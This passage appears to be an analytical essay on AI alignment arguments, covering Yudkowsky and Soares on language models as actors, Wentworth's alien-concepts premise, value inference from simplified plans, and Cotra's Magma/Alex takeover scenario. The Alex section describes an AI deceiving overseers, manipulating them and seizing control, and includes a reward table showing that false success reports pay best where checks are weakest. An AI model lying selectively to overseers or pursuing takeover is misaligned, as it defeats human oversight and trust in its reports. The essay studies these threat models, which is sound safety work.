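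*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they won't. Its example is an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and being drunk would make her worse at it because she might confuse one customer with another. People often predict anger by becoming a little angry themselves, but this works because their brains are alike. A language model starts out nothing like the people it predicts, so it can't use this shortcut. On this view, a model that speaks kindly is performing, and whatever produces the performance is unfamiliar to us.

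This is a good argument against inferring a model's goals from how it talks. It is weaker against the claim about characters, which concerns the knowledge that guides the model's actions. An actress who stays in character as a careful accountant, and who knows enough accounting, will fill in a tax return carefully. But she may stop acting, or face a situation where it is unclear what the accountant would do. A model that has to search for unusual plans may also go beyond the situations familiar to its character, and then the goal of the search matters.

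### If the AI's concepts are different

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to explain most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky by a single premise. His best guess is that Yudkowsky expects an AI to have fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. If an AI's concepts were that alien, Wentworth would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable, since neither instructions nor values would reliably mean anything to the AI. He gives this view a 10% to 20% chance of being right.

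Wentworth first presents an extreme case in which a faithful translation of a human concept is too long to fit in the AI at all. He says the more realistic worry is a translation that fits but is so long that people would need very high precision to instil it. The argument therefore depends partly on how compact the translation is.

Suppose the AI could interpret an instruction in 2^L equally likely ways. A yes-or-no example rules out half of them at best, so people need at least L examples to settle which one they mean. A 20-bit translation might need only 20 well-chosen examples, but a 5,000-bit translation needs at least 5,000, and the AI might get wrong any distinction they miss. For example, a plucked chicken fits the old definition of a human as a featherless biped, so the definition needs an exception for chickens, and then probably others. A system that already had the concept "human"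 would need only a pointer to it.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that he expects an AI to share some concepts that are useful for predicting the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less overlap on concepts about what one can do, and least on concepts that depend on how the thinker works. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand" and instead sort things by how well each of seven methods works on them. He counts human values and corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction) among the concepts that depend heavily on the thinker.

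If he is right, agreement is weakest on the concepts that planning needs most. But a commenter pointed out that predicting people also depends on facts about their internal workings. A model that writes for the engineer has a reason to represent what he finds easy to understand, even if nothing is easy or hard for the model itself. Language models' representations of beliefs and emotions make this reply fairly persuasive for systems trained on human text. It is weaker for an AI that learned mainly by acting in the world, and it doesn't show that the AI would care about what it represents.

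Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether training can point an AI in any intended direction. Wentworth answered that they mostly agreed on this. He didn't expect current kinds of training to do so reliably, and hoped something like retargeting the search might work instead. Retargeting the search was still his plan at the end of 2025. *The Plan* places it in the middle of a range of possible plans, and treats the theory of natural abstraction as the obstacle that most of them share. A commenter there objected that concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours, and that even an AI that had them might not extend them to new situations as we would after further reflection.

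### Inferring values from simplified plans

An AI that shares our concepts can still misread our values if it ignores how people plan. In the maze experiments, people left out obstacles that didn't seem worth considering. An observer who assumes they considered every obstacle will mistake some of these omissions for preferences.

Suppose the engineer chooses a project whose description mentions weekend work near the end. In this invented example, an assistant starts with a 30% chance that he doesn't mind working weekends. If he doesn't mind, he chooses such a project 80% of the time. If he does mind and has noticed the requirement, he chooses it 10% of the time. An assistant that assumes he noticed will conclude that the chance he doesn't mind is

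(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%.

Now suppose he overlooks the requirement 70% of the time, and then chooses the project 80% of the time whatever he feels about weekends. If he minds, his overall chance of choosing it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59%. The correct conclusion is then

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.59) = 37%.

More observations won't correct the first assistant. If the engineer does mind weekends, each further choice of this kind adds on average about 0.9 bits of apparent evidence that he doesn't. The assistant grows more certain of the wrong answer and may offer him more weekend work. It may have exactly the right concepts of weekends, projects and preferences, but it lacks a model of the smaller set of facts that he used when he made the choice.

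This also matters for alignment by default, because later training might include people's choices and ratings among its examples. Mistakes that come from simplified planning are systematic, so a network can learn to predict them.

### Knowledge of the overseers

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes how an AI might use such mistakes against its overseers. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, partly by rewarding it when people rate its work highly. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most capable model it can, that this method of training scales to extremely powerful systems, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. The argument then continues:

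1. Training makes Alex a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world.
2. Alex understands how people train it, including the psychology of its designers.
3. People make systematic mistakes when they judge its work, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward.
4. Alex's knowledge of these mistakes is in a form that it can use for planning (compactness, and not stated separately).
5. Alex will therefore try to look safe at all times while manipulating people when that pays, and will probably try to take control once their hold on it weakens.

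Cotra concluded that, under the three assumptions, an AI takeover was more likely than not. She deliberately simplified the story and expected real development to be slower and less tidy. If Magma caught and penalised an early attempt to seize control, Alex might learn to be more patient.

Cotra argues that Alex will act on what it understands because training pushes it to maximise reward. She also assumes that Alex is a good planner. But an AI can know a great deal about people in a form that helps it predict text without helping it choose what to do, as the tests of theory of mind showed for some models. Training can push Alex to use its knowledge only if that knowledge is already usable or training can make it usable.

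An invented example shows how much this could matter. Alex gets a reward of 0.2 for admitting that it failed at a task. A false report of success earns it 1 if the overseer believes the report and −1 if the overseer catches it. The overseer catches 10% of false reports on half of the tasks and 90% on the other half.

| What Alex does when it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always admits it | 0.2 |
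| Always reports success | 0.0 |
| Reports success only where overseers rarely catch it | 0.5 |

Lying helps Alex here only when it uses a good model of the overseers to choose its lies. Alex could learn the third policy by trial and error if the same kinds of task kept coming up. With a new overseer or an unfamiliar task, it would have to work out what the overseer was likely to check.

If the knowledge were not in a usable form, Alex might still flatter people and exaggerate its results, since training would reward any habit that worked. Those habits would be a real problem, but they would be less likely to carry over to situations that training had not covered, such as a takeover, which Alex could hardly practise. Overseers would also have a better chance of catching Alex by changing how they checked its work. These limits might not last, because Alex could reason in writing about its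 overseers or gain a better model of them through more training.

Cotra's argument holds even if Alex doesn't share our concepts. Alex could sort its overseers into types that no psychologist would recognise, as the teacher did with pupils, and still manipulate them if the types predicted how they would respond. Retargeting the search works only if researchers can recognise a concept as the one they meant. An AI with compact but alien concepts of people would therefore pose the danger Cotra describes and be especially hard to correct with Wentworth's method.

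Persuasion experiments partly support the missing premise, since o3 used a description of its target well when it had one but often failed to obtain that information itself. An overseer's habits may be easier to learn than a stranger's, because a model in training gets repeated feedback on its work.
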